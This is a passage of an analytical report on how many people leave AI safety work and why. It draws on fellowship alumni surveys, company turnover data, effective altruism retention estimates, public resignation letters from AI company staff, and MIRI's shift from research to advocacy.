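In practice the rate changes with time. Newcomers often have short contracts and few friends in the field, and some soon find that the work doesn't suit them. Those who are still there after five years have mostly got past these problems. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours allowed for this in *More empirical data on ‘value drift’* (2020), a review of data on effective altruists. In one example he supposed that 10% of the most committed members leave in the first five years, 7% of the rest in the next five, and 15% of those remaining over the following 20. About 71% would then remain after 30 years. If the rate of the first five years continued throughout, only 53% would.

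A fast-growing program's overall retention rate can understate attrition, because most of its alumni finished recently and have had little time to leave. If a fellowship trained 100 people three years ago, 200 two years ago and 400 last year, and 10% of those remaining left the field each year, about 85% of all alumni would still be in the field, but only 73% of the oldest group. Anyone who read the 85% as a three-year retention rate would conclude that about 5% leave each year instead of 10%.

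### What happened to MATS alumni

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those alumni. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI system could do), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Only one respondent chose capabilities work.

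A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni. Of these, 56 reported working on alignment, 16 reported doing something else and 85 did not answer. Depending on what those 85 are doing, the share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%.

| Assumption about who answered | Share of all alumni in alignment work |
|---|---|
| Nobody who stayed silent was still in alignment work | 36% |
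| Alumni in alignment work were three times as likely to answer as others | 54% |
| Twice as likely | 64% |
| Equally likely | 78% |
| Everyone who stayed silent was still in alignment work | 90% |

The extremes are hard to believe, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. Someone who has gone back to web development has less reason to answer the survey than someone who hopes to work with MATS again, so the true share was probably below 78%. It seems most likely to have been between 64% and 78%.

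The categories may instead overstate attrition, because "alignment work" is narrower than AI safety work. One respondent, for instance, wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government and might have fitted neither category. Another, a postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time, had left the field by the definition used here.

Some alumni also described insecure work in their comments. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found working on short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Of all respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

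MATS followed up with 36 fellows about five months after their four-month extension ended in July 2024. All had earned a mentor's endorsement and outside funding. Of the 18 who answered, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, 4 (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and 3 (17%) had no job or other paid position.

The "some safety-related work" group is probably too large. The three groups account for all 18 people, so it seems to include one person who was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. Here too, half the people asked did not answer. If none of the missing 18 had full-time safety work, the share who did would fall to 31%, and if all of them had it, the share would rise to 81%.

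Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. The report gives two figures for the share with jobs at safety organizations, 6% in its summary and about 17% later on. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because it makes the categories add up to 18 people. Almost everyone who completed a survey at the end of the extension had hoped to join an existing safety organization, and many had hoped to join a frontier AI company. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier company and did so. One person got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety.

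MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of positions and partly on fellows lacking a backup plan or technical experience. Three people are too few to give a useful unemployment rate, but their cases show that a fellow with a mentor's backing, a grant and months of additional research can still be without paid work five months later.

### Why MATS's later figures look better

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 responses. It had trained more than 450 people by about that time, so roughly a quarter responded. The published table covers 106 respondents, and between 83% and 100% of those in each cohort worked at an AI safety organization.

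Those percentages are doubtful. The written summary of the same data puts the share at "50–80%+". The table also has a column for frontier AI companies, and adding up the cohorts gives about 95% of respondents at a safety organization and 81% at a frontier company, so most people would have to be in both columns. In the most recent cohort, all 18 respondents appear under frontier companies, which is hard to reconcile with the difficulty the 2024 fellows had in getting such jobs. A coding error or a very loose definition seems more likely than a hiring boom that large.

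The survey would be a poor measure of retention even if its categories were clear. About 59% of the 106 respondents came from the seventh or eighth cohort, so many had only just finished. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

In a call for applications to its ninth cohort, MATS also wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Leaving out the newest graduates makes this a better measure of retention. In 2026 the MATS website gave the same 80% for its alumni generally, by then more than 527 people, without the cut-off date. Neither page explains the method. After its first alumni survey, MATS said it was separately researching where every former fellow worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that research, it is better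 evidence than any of the surveys because it doesn't depend on people answering, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

Suppose the 80% is right and that the average alumnus in the group had finished two years earlier. The formula would give an exit rate of about 11% a year, but it would treat fellows who never found a post as if they had worked in the field and then left. Two very different histories could produce the same 80%:

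| | Never find a post | Leave each year after that | Remain after two years | Remain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to enter, easy to stay | 15% | 3% | 80% | 63% |
| Easy to enter, hard to stay | 5% | 8% | 80% | 41% |

In the first case the field would need more jobs for beginners, and in the second it would need to treat its experienced staff better. A single count after two years can't distinguish the two cases. MATS could tell them apart by reporting, from its own records, how many alumni ever held a safety job or grant after the fellowship and how many of those still do.

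### Other fellowships and courses

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Christopher Clay, who went through the profiles, estimated that around 80% worked in AI safety, and described the result as a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract some of the data. When a reader asked how he had decided who counted, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

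The profiles came from people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has moved to another field may omit a three-month placement or stop updating their profile, so people who left are probably underrepresented. The dataset also included current fellows, who are in the field by definition.

Clay was somewhat reassured that MATS reports a similar percentage. But 218 of his 647 profiles, about a third, came from MATS, so the two figures partly describe the same people. Several readers were surprised that the percentage was so high, and Clay agreed it would be surprising if the other fellowships really kept as many people as MATS.

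His count of repeat fellowships is more reliable because it required less judgment. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 had done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 19.4% |
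| Apart Labs | 52 | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 11.1% |

The true share who go on to another fellowship must be higher than 11.1%, because current fellows haven't had the chance and people are less likely to list a minor program on LinkedIn. Clay thought so much repetition looked inefficient, since none of these programs is designed to be much more senior than the others. One reader saw it as normal, reasoning that if a fellowship is a few months of funding and mentorship for changing careers, some people will need three months and others six.

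Both could be right about different fellows. But a person on a second or third fellowship counts as retained in attrition figures while still having no lasting job. If a fifth of ERA's alumni are in that position, part of its apparent retention is people still looking for permanent work. Some of them will eventually give up, and a count taken before then will miss them.

Online courses have lower figures because they recruit people earlier. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people, of whom only 18 were working on AI safety at the time. About two years later, the organizers surveyed participants, checked their websites and LinkedIn pages, and found that 123 (37%) were working roughly full-time in the field. Nearly all of the remaining 63% had never held a safety job, so they don't count as people who left.

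The organizers describe the increase from 18 to 123 people working in the field as 105 people, and then go through what those 105 had planned to do before the course. Taken literally, this means that all 18 of the original workers were still in the field two years later, but the organizers may have subtracted 18 from 123 without checking each person. Even if they did check, a group of 18 with no departures is compatible with a true loss of up to about 15% over two years, or 8% a year. These 18 were also presumably less likely to leave than most workers, because they had signed up for an alignment course while working in the field.

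### Staff turnover at AI companies

Companies have better records of who works for them, but they rarely publish retention figures for safety staff. The closest substitute is data on all employees from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to calculate what share of each company's new hires were still there at the end of their second year.

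| Company | Still there after two years | Implied turnover per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's 80% as the retention rate for "employees hired over the last two years", which would include people who had just joined, but SignalFire counted only people who had joined at least two years earlier. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figure covers hires from 2021 to early 2023, when Anthropic was new. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI still have such small staffs and short histories that their retention is difficult to assess. SignalFire also acknowledges that people get dates wrong on LinkedIn or forget to update their profiles.

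The bigger drawback for AI safety is that these percentages cover all staff, from chip engineers to recruiters. By Olson's count, safety staff make up about 3% of the workforce at the leading companies. If they left at twice the rate of their colleagues, so that 60% remained after two years instead of 80%, the company's overall retention rate would drop by less than one percentage point. A safety team could therefore lose most of its members without a noticeable change in SignalFire's data.

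Turnover also includes many moves between AI companies, which don't take a safety researcher out of the field. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor.

For these reasons, company turnover is best treated as a rough ceiling on the rate at which people leave AI safety work. If safety staff leave at about the same rate as other employees, between 11% and 18% of those at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI leave their company each year, and some of them leave the field. Turnover doesn't include people who switch to capabilities work without changing employer, so they would have to be added.

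### Older estimates from effective altruism

Effective altruists were trying to measure how long people stay in their movement before anyone surveyed AI safety fellows. Their estimates are useful because they cover longer periods and include many people who worked for EA organizations. But they measure commitment to the EA community and its causes, so someone who left AI safety to work on malaria would count as retained.

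Todd's 2020 review drew on six sources, most of them lists of people whom he and his colleagues could check from memory. One was the attendance list of a 2014 weekend retreat. Six years later, about 10 of the 69 attendees (14%) had dropped out, meaning they had both left the community and stopped doing work it considers high-impact. None of the 14 staff and only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out. Nearly all the dropouts had been less involved to begin with.

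From these sources Todd estimated how many people would reduce their involvement over five years. The last column applies the formula to his figures.

| Group | Five-year loss | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged people with close social ties to EA (about 500) | 10% | 2.1% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged people | 20% | 4.4% |
| Enthusiasts without close social ties to EA | 30% | 6.9% |
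| People who pledged to donate through Giving What We Can but were otherwise uninvolved | 40% | 9.7% |

These losses include people who cut back without quitting, and they can outnumber those who quit. In an informal count by Joey Savoie, 7 of 16 people who had been giving the equivalent of half their income had stopped giving that much within five years. According to a later recollection, only about two of the seven had left EA altogether.

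Todd estimated losses on the assumption that EA would continue in something like its current form, and left readers to add their own estimate of the risk of collapse. He also pointed out that EA had not yet been through a major public scandal, and that departures might be concentrated around such events. His figures therefore describe how many people drift away in ordinary times. He also wondered whether many would leave in their thirties and forties as they had children or bought homes, which the data couldn't show because most members were under 35. Most of the AI safety workforce is likewise too new to have reached that stage.

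The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online forum for the movement, tested Todd's middle estimate the following year. CEA (2021) followed up on 129 people who had said at a 2020 online conference that they worked for an EA organization. Automatic matching showed that 70% of them had used one of CEA's services again, for example by attending an event or reading a forum post while logged in. A staff member looked up the other 39 by hand. Six seemed to have left EA employment, a retention rate of 95.3% over roughly a year. Todd's estimate that 20% leave over five years is equivalent to an annual retention rate of 95.6%.

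The close agreement is partly luck. With only six departures, the true annual loss could be between about 2% and 10%. The test was also lenient, because someone who had resigned and joined a bank would pass if they had read a single forum post. CEA looked up people's jobs only when they had left no other trace. The 4.7% is probably too low as a measure of how many people left their EA jobs for good.

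Among all effective altruists, including casual ones, losses are much higher. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* estimated that about 60% remain after four to five years, a loss of 10% to 12% a year. It compared the roughly 1,500 people who took the 2014 survey with the 885 respondents in 2018 who said they joined in 2014 or earlier. This method errs in both directions. It counts members who skipped the 2018 survey as having left, but people who joined in 2014 and first took the survey in 2018 offset some of those who did leave.

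The same analysis also matched respondents by email address and found far fewer of them. Only 27% of those who gave an address in 2017 used it again in the 2018 survey, as did 15% of the 2015 group after three years. Most of the missing people can't have left the movement. If 73% of members quit every year, only about 2% would remain after three years, not 15%. The low figures mainly reflect people who changed their address, didn't give it again or didn't take the survey, so a missing response doesn't show that someone left.

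Whether any of these rates is high depends on what is normal for a cause. *Retention in EA* (2021), drawing on a day's search for comparisons, estimated five-year losses of 54% for the most engaged teenagers in Southern Baptist youth ministries and 53% to 77% for vegetarians, compared with Todd's 20%. It concluded that EA was probably a little better than average at keeping committed members. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as leaving. In the church study, 42% of the most engaged teenagers no longer reported high involvement when researchers surveyed them as young adults, but only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement. The church also found its respondents through its own mailing lists and Facebook groups, which were unlikely to include people who had left for good.

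### The study nobody has done

No source has tracked a defined group of working AI safety researchers over time. The fellowship figures start with people who may never have had a job in the field, the company figures cover all employees, and the EA figures follow members of a community. The best guess seems to be that roughly 5% to 10% of people with established jobs leave the field each year. CEA's estimate for EA employees was just under 5%, which is probably too low, while the 11% to 18% turnover at AI companies includes many people who stay in the field. At 5% to 10%, 55 to 110 people would leave a workforce of 1,100 each year, or 150 to 300 would leave a workforce of 3,000. The evidence is weak enough that a true rate of 3% or 13% would not be very surprising.

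A better study would start with a list of everyone who held a safety job or grant on a particular day, excluding current fellows. Team pages and funders' published grants would supply most of the names. Researchers would record each person's seniority, employer, contract length and share of time spent on safety, and ask about burnout and plans to leave. Todd recommended a similar study for EA, which would collect enough background information to compare different kinds of people and try hard to find every one of them after five years. Annual checks would be better for AI safety, because a person could leave, come back and leave again within five years.

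The researchers would then look everyone up, including those who didn't answer the questionnaire. They would record separately whether each person had changed employer, gone part-time, moved to capabilities work or left the field. People they couldn't trace would be counted separately. Anyone not working in safety at two yearly checks in a row would count as having left. Asking about burnout at the start would avoid relying on leavers' memories of it.

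The field's small size limits what even this study could show. CEA calculated that it would need 185 people to notice if annual retention fell from 95% to 90%, a doubling of departures. That calculation treats the 95% as exactly known. Comparing two samples, each with its own sampling error, would take about 430 people in each.

Finding out whether burnout causes people to leave would be harder still. Suppose that 5% of the workforce leaves each year, that two in five are burned out, and that burned-out people are 2.1 times as likely to leave, as at Stanford. About 7.3% of the burned-out group and 3.5% of the others would leave each year. The study would need about 1,100 people, which is McAleese's count of the entire field, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year. Following 400 people for three years would give roughly as much information.

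## What people say when they leave AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about why people leave AI companies comes from those who publish their reasons, in goodbye letters to colleagues, newspaper essays or posts on X. These accounts contain details that retention figures don't, but few people who leave write one, and some of those who do have signed contracts that limit what they can say.

### Who publishes, and what they can say

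Researchers who leave an AI company because they think it is endangering the public have much more reason to explain why publicly than those who leave to earn more at a competitor or live near their parents. Some people also encourage them to speak out. Rob Wiblin, for example, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff should object loudly to bad decisions, and sometimes quit and speak up in public.

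The press and social media give a few statements most of the attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg notes that a larger audience doesn't make a claim more credible, and thinks Coxon benefited from a public that had recently turned against data centers. Quieter exits get little attention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* gave most of its space to Sharma and two sentences to three other people who had recently left Anthropic, including a safety researcher. All three seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry.

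Until May 2024, OpenAI also restricted what former staff could say. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticize it. If they refused, it threatened to take back shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, or prevent them from selling those shares. Willison (2024) quotes a Vox report that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. OpenAI may not have asked everyone to sign, since Geoffrey Irving apparently never received such an agreement. After the terms became public, the company told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their shares, NBC Los Angeles reported. According to Quartz, it also released them from the promise unless the company had promised the same in return.

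Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says the company never tied such promises to shares but used to include them by default in severance agreements. Safety researcher Neel Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he signed one in 2022 in return for cash and had to keep it secret. Anthropic released him from it when he asked.

These agreements make it hard to infer a trend from public statements. Former OpenAI staff could have criticized the company more often after May 2024 even if the number who were unhappy had not grown. The silence of someone who left in 2021 is also poor evidence that she was content.

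Ordinary confidentiality still limits what leavers can say, and those who hold shares could lose money if their criticism hurt the company. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that stock makes up nearly two-thirds of what Anthropic spends on personnel. People also want to part on good terms with colleagues they like, so a goodbye letter may leave out complaints that its author would make in private.

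### Six accounts

The table covers six people who explained themselves publicly after OpenAI dropped its terms.

| Person and last job | Left | Main reason or concern | Plans or next step | Left AI safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie Campbell, policy research at OpenAI | Late 2024 | No place left for her kind of work | A break, then another role in safety or policy | Did not intend to |
| Steven Adler, safety research at OpenAI | November 2024 | The pace of AI development | Independent research | No |
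| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | A wish to write and to act with more integrity | Poetry, coaching and group work | Apparently |
| Zoë Hitzig, research and safety policy at OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Fellowship at Harvard | Unclear |
| Shaya Zarkesh, research infrastructure at Anthropic | About August 2026 | Doubt that Anthropic makes the world better | Not stated | Was not doing it |
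| Jacob Coxon, model training at Anthropic | September 2026 | The race to build superintelligence | A nonprofit, perhaps safety research | Was not doing it |

Hitzig's reason for leaving is the clearest case of disagreement with an employer. In her New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she worries that ad income will give OpenAI a strong incentive to override its own advertising rules, as she thinks happened with Facebook's privacy promises. She expects the first ads to follow those rules, and she doesn't call advertising immoral. She had also slowly concluded that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she joined to help answer, so the ads seem to have confirmed an existing doubt. It is hard to say whether she has left the field, partly because manipulation through advertising may not count as a severe risk from advanced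 AI, in which case some of her old job may not have been AI safety work.

Campbell's departure was partly involuntary. She told colleagues that the past year's changes had unsettled her, and that she could no longer see a place for her work at OpenAI after a close colleague left and the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team. She expected to do more for safety from outside the company.

News reports can present a worry as a motive, as one did in Adler's case. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* says he resigned because the pace of AI development terrified him. In the posts it quotes, Adler says that he has left and that he is "pretty terrified", but not that one caused the other. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, adds that he called the global race toward human-level AI a "very risky gamble", which makes a link plausible. BGR's *ChatGPT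 Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* notes that he waited from mid-November until late January to announce his departure, so a count of exits by headline date would put his in the wrong year. He was still working on the problem the following September, when Frazier and Adler (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, introduced him as an independent researcher on preparing for human-level AI.

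Zarkesh is the best example of someone who doubted the work, though the doubt was about whether the company was doing good, not about alignment research itself. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes a chain of reasoning at Anthropic that looked sound at each step. If Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors, it should stay ahead of them, and staying ahead then justifies giving up safety commitments. Zarkesh also thinks this reasoning gives employees a motive to distrust competitors, because they would otherwise have to ask whether their own work was harmful.

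The letter appeared about three months after Zarkesh resigned, and after hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. Zarkesh says some of the original reservations grew stronger in that time. A letter written on the last day might therefore have been milder, and Zarkesh might have given a different main reason in an exit interview.

Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon accused both his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in the future. His resignation after four months at the company is therefore evidence of what he expected to happen, not of a specific breach. He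 gave up his first Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested.

Neither Coxon nor Zarkesh left AI safety work as defined here, because both did capabilities work. Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Zarkesh researched how to train models to use computers, then led an infrastructure team. Coxon's exit could bring the safety field a researcher and some money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he plans to work for a nonprofit and has pledged the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organizations. He would ideally do safety research himself, but he thinks there isn't enough time and that only political action will slow the companies down.

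Fear of AI alone can't explain who leaves, because many people who share it stay. Lichtenberg reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter that July asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. To learn why one worried researcher resigns and another doesn't, someone would have to ask both about their influence at work, savings, families and health.

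### Nobody says they were exhausted

None of the six gives exhaustion as a reason for leaving. Campbell planned a break and Sharma wanted a period of silence to rest, but people often rest between jobs. AFP's reporter wrote that more than two months of media attention after Coxon left had taken a toll on him, though Coxon said he felt fine.

Burnout probably played a part in at least one of these exits. About 43% of the physicians who left Stanford had reported burnout. If that rate applied here and the six were a random sample, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of them was burned out. They are not a random sample, and people who publish statements may be less burned out than others who leave. But they also have good reasons not to mention burnout. Readers could blame exhaustion for a warning about AI and dismiss it, and a future employer might read the statement too.

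Public statements by people who leave AI companies are a poor measure of burnout. They are better evidence about disagreements with an employer, which people have more reason to publish, but they can't show how common such disagreements are among people who leave quietly.

### One letter, several readings

In *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), Mrinank Sharma reprints the letter he sent to colleagues. The writer Frank Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and readers could find very different reasons for his departure in it.

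The letter can be read as a protest, though Sharma also praises Anthropic for making difficult decisions. He writes that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and a footnote mentions two internal documents on the subject that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing. PC Gamer took this as a hint that Anthropic was departing from its principles to compete. Sharma says, however, that he has seen the same failing in himself and throughout society. CNN and City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* both quoted his remark that it is hard to let values govern actions, but left out the next sentence, in which he includes himself. The omission made the remark sound more like an accusation.

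The letter also fits burnout, though less well. Sharma writes that he "continuously" finds himself reckoning with a world in peril, and he said on X that he would become invisible for a while. But he doesn't describe feeling exhausted, cynical or ineffective, and he lists achievements he is proud of, including defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism that were put into use.

His wish to place poetic truth beside scientific truth may suggest that he had come to doubt whether technical work was enough. But he never says his research failed, and he writes that he achieved what he wanted at the company.

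The evidence best supports the view that he left because other work attracted him. He says he plans to write, coach, work with groups and perhaps take a poetry degree. Attraction to this work also explains his choice better than protest does, since someone who objected only to Anthropic could have continued safety research at a university or nonprofit. The pressures he describes probably made leaving easier, but outsiders can't tell how much without the two documents.

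Press reports also disagreed about how senior Sharma was. PC Gamer called him Anthropic's safety lead in its headline. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The company had an interest in playing down what was still a serious loss, but its statement is consistent with CNN's own description of him as head of the Safeguards Research team.

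### Is there an exodus?

CNN described Sharma and Hitzig as part of a "wave" of researchers and executives who were leaving and raising the alarm. City AM wrote that several safety researchers had left the companies and compared high-profile departures to a canary in a coal mine. To show that safety staff are leaving in unusual numbers, one needs to know how many have left, how many the companies had, and how many leave in an ordinary year.

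Neither article counts the safety staff who left. CNN's story covers at least ten recent departures: Sharma, Hitzig, a safety executive whom OpenAI fired, two xAI co-founders and at least five other xAI employees. OpenAI accused the executive of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Elon Musk said a reorganization at xAI had required parting ways with some people. As far as the story shows, only Sharma and Hitzig were safety staff who had resigned. City AM names the same two and acknowledges that ethics was not always the only reason people gave for leaving.

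Anthropic's stock-market filing puts its workforce at about 5,300, according to TechRadar, and Olson counted about 373 safety staff across four companies. A normal departure rate is available only for company staff in general. SignalFire's data imply rates of 11% to 18% a year at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

If the 373 safety staff left at the same rate as their colleagues, about 41 to 67 would leave each year, or roughly one a week. At that rate, two or more would leave by chance alone in about a quarter of weeks, so it is not very surprising that Sharma and Hitzig left on the same Monday in February. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) confirms the date for Hitzig. Two people going public in one week is rarer, but OpenAI began testing ads that week, which gave Hitzig a reason for her timing.

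The number of public statements depends on how many safety staff there are, what share of them leave, and what share of leavers publish. A run of statements is therefore not enough to tell whether turnover has risen or leavers have become more likely to publish. If one leaver in 20 published a statement, ordinary turnover would produce two or three a year from these companies, and doubled turnover would produce four to seven. The same increase would occur at ordinary turnover if one leaver in ten published, perhaps because OpenAI had lifted its restrictions or because a resignation post had just reached 100 million people.

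Short tenure can also reflect rapid hiring rather than high turnover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. A company that doubled its staff in nine months would have the same median even if nobody had left. The investor attributes the figure to rapid hiring, and Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic.

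The claim of an exodus is therefore unproven, but SignalFire's company-wide data from 2025 can't rule it out. Losses could also be severe within a single team. Eight resignations from a ten-person team would be only about 2% of Olson's 373, but the team would probably have to abandon much of its work.

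## Disillusionment with research progress

Some people leave AI safety work, or change what they do in it, because they no longer believe the research will succeed. Disillusionment is a change of belief, so a researcher who expected a project to fail from the start isn't disillusioned when it does. People who describe this change make at least four different claims, and each calls for a different response.

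| What the person now believes | What would make sense if it is true |
|---|---|
| Nobody can solve the problem in time | Work on gaining time, for instance through policy |
| This line of research doesn't work | Switch to another one |
| The research is useful, but my part in it isn't | Get more training, change roles or change careers |
| The research helps the companies it was meant to restrain | Change employer or topic, or stop |

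People can also stop believing that AI is dangerous, in which case the speed of safety research no longer matters to them. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* is an account by someone who spent about a decade convinced that AI was humanity's greatest threat, then changed their mind after reading David Deutsch on knowledge and creativity.

### How MIRI lost hope in its research

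The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to alignment around 2003, lost confidence first in its own research program and then in the whole field's chances of success. The program, which began in 2017 and was mostly secret, aimed to find a way to build AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by current methods. Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left for other work, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

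Three years later, MIRI was just as pessimistic about everyone else's research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), called it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, partly because of this pessimism and partly because, as its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains, its leaders had become more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, says the aim is to convince major powers to shut down that development worldwide. Soares and Yudkowsky later made this case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

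Lack of money doesn't explain MIRI's shift toward advocacy. MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. If anything, the shift was a financial risk, because MIRI didn't know whether its research funders would also pay for advocacy.

In the strategy update, one staff member disagreed with the decision, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies were scarcer than appeals to the public. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

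### What MIRI's researchers did next

In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of how intelligent agents reason and make decisions. MIRI said its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time. One reader asked why an organization campaigning for a pause wouldn't fund research that could make use of the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders had too little hope for this particular research to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it did more good than harm.

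The researchers had not given up on their work. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, after just over a month without a job, that he expected to continue much the same work. His main question is when an AI that can rewrite itself would preserve properties such as safety. The leaders' disillusionment therefore ended the jobs of people who didn't share it. The team members left the organization involuntarily but planned to stay in the field.

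Thomas Kwa lost faith in his research at MIRI. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses the year he spent there on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team would examine a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days or months. Kwa went part-time after six months, when he realized that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's research methods and poor communication between them. He also thought he would have left sooner if he had heard an outside researcher's criticisms earlier.

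Thomas Kwa wanted his next project to give clearer feedback, and was most excited about control and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). According to his METR staff profile, he then did interpretability research through MATS and joined METR. Changing research areas fits his complaint, since the failure of one approach is a reason to try another.

Some moves away from MIRI involved no visible disillusionment. *Why I'm joining Anthropic* describes a move by someone who kept a formal tie to MIRI as a research associate, had nothing against it, and mainly wished it would hire more researchers. MIRI's account doesn't cover where the staff who left in 2020 went, so it is unclear how many stopped working on AI safety.

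### From slow progress to leaving

Getting from "my field is not making progress" to "I should leave" takes several steps:

1. The field is making too little progress.
2. More work is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.
3. Work that is unlikely to succeed isn't worth doing.
4. I have something better to do outside the field.

The first premise is hard to check because research takes so long to judge. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, an essay from November 2022, drew a long discussion about who should do alignment research. One participant had heard from researchers that less than six months of work is hard to evaluate and that one to two years is more realistic. The participant also cited the alignment researcher John Wentworth's claim that people have about five years of bad ideas to get through first. These are secondhand impressions, but if they are roughly right, one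 fruitless year by a junior team is weak evidence about whether its approach could ever work. A reply to Kwa defended investing in such early conceptual work. However, Kwa felt that the team had learned very little from the directions it abandoned, and if so, more years might not have helped.

How researchers judge progress also depends on how soon they expect human-level AI. Soares thought MIRI was moving too slowly for the timeline he expected. The same research could look promising to someone who expects such systems in 40 years and hopeless to someone who expects them in four. Forecasts varied even within MIRI. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median was nine years, but one person said 52.

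A low chance of success reduces the value of trying, but by less than one might think. Suppose that doubling the field's effort would double the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A 50% chance would then rise to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points, and a 5% chance would rise to about 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. A 95% chance would rise by only 2.4 points, so on these assumptions the extra effort would do more good on a problem with a 5% chance of being solved than on one with a 95% chance.

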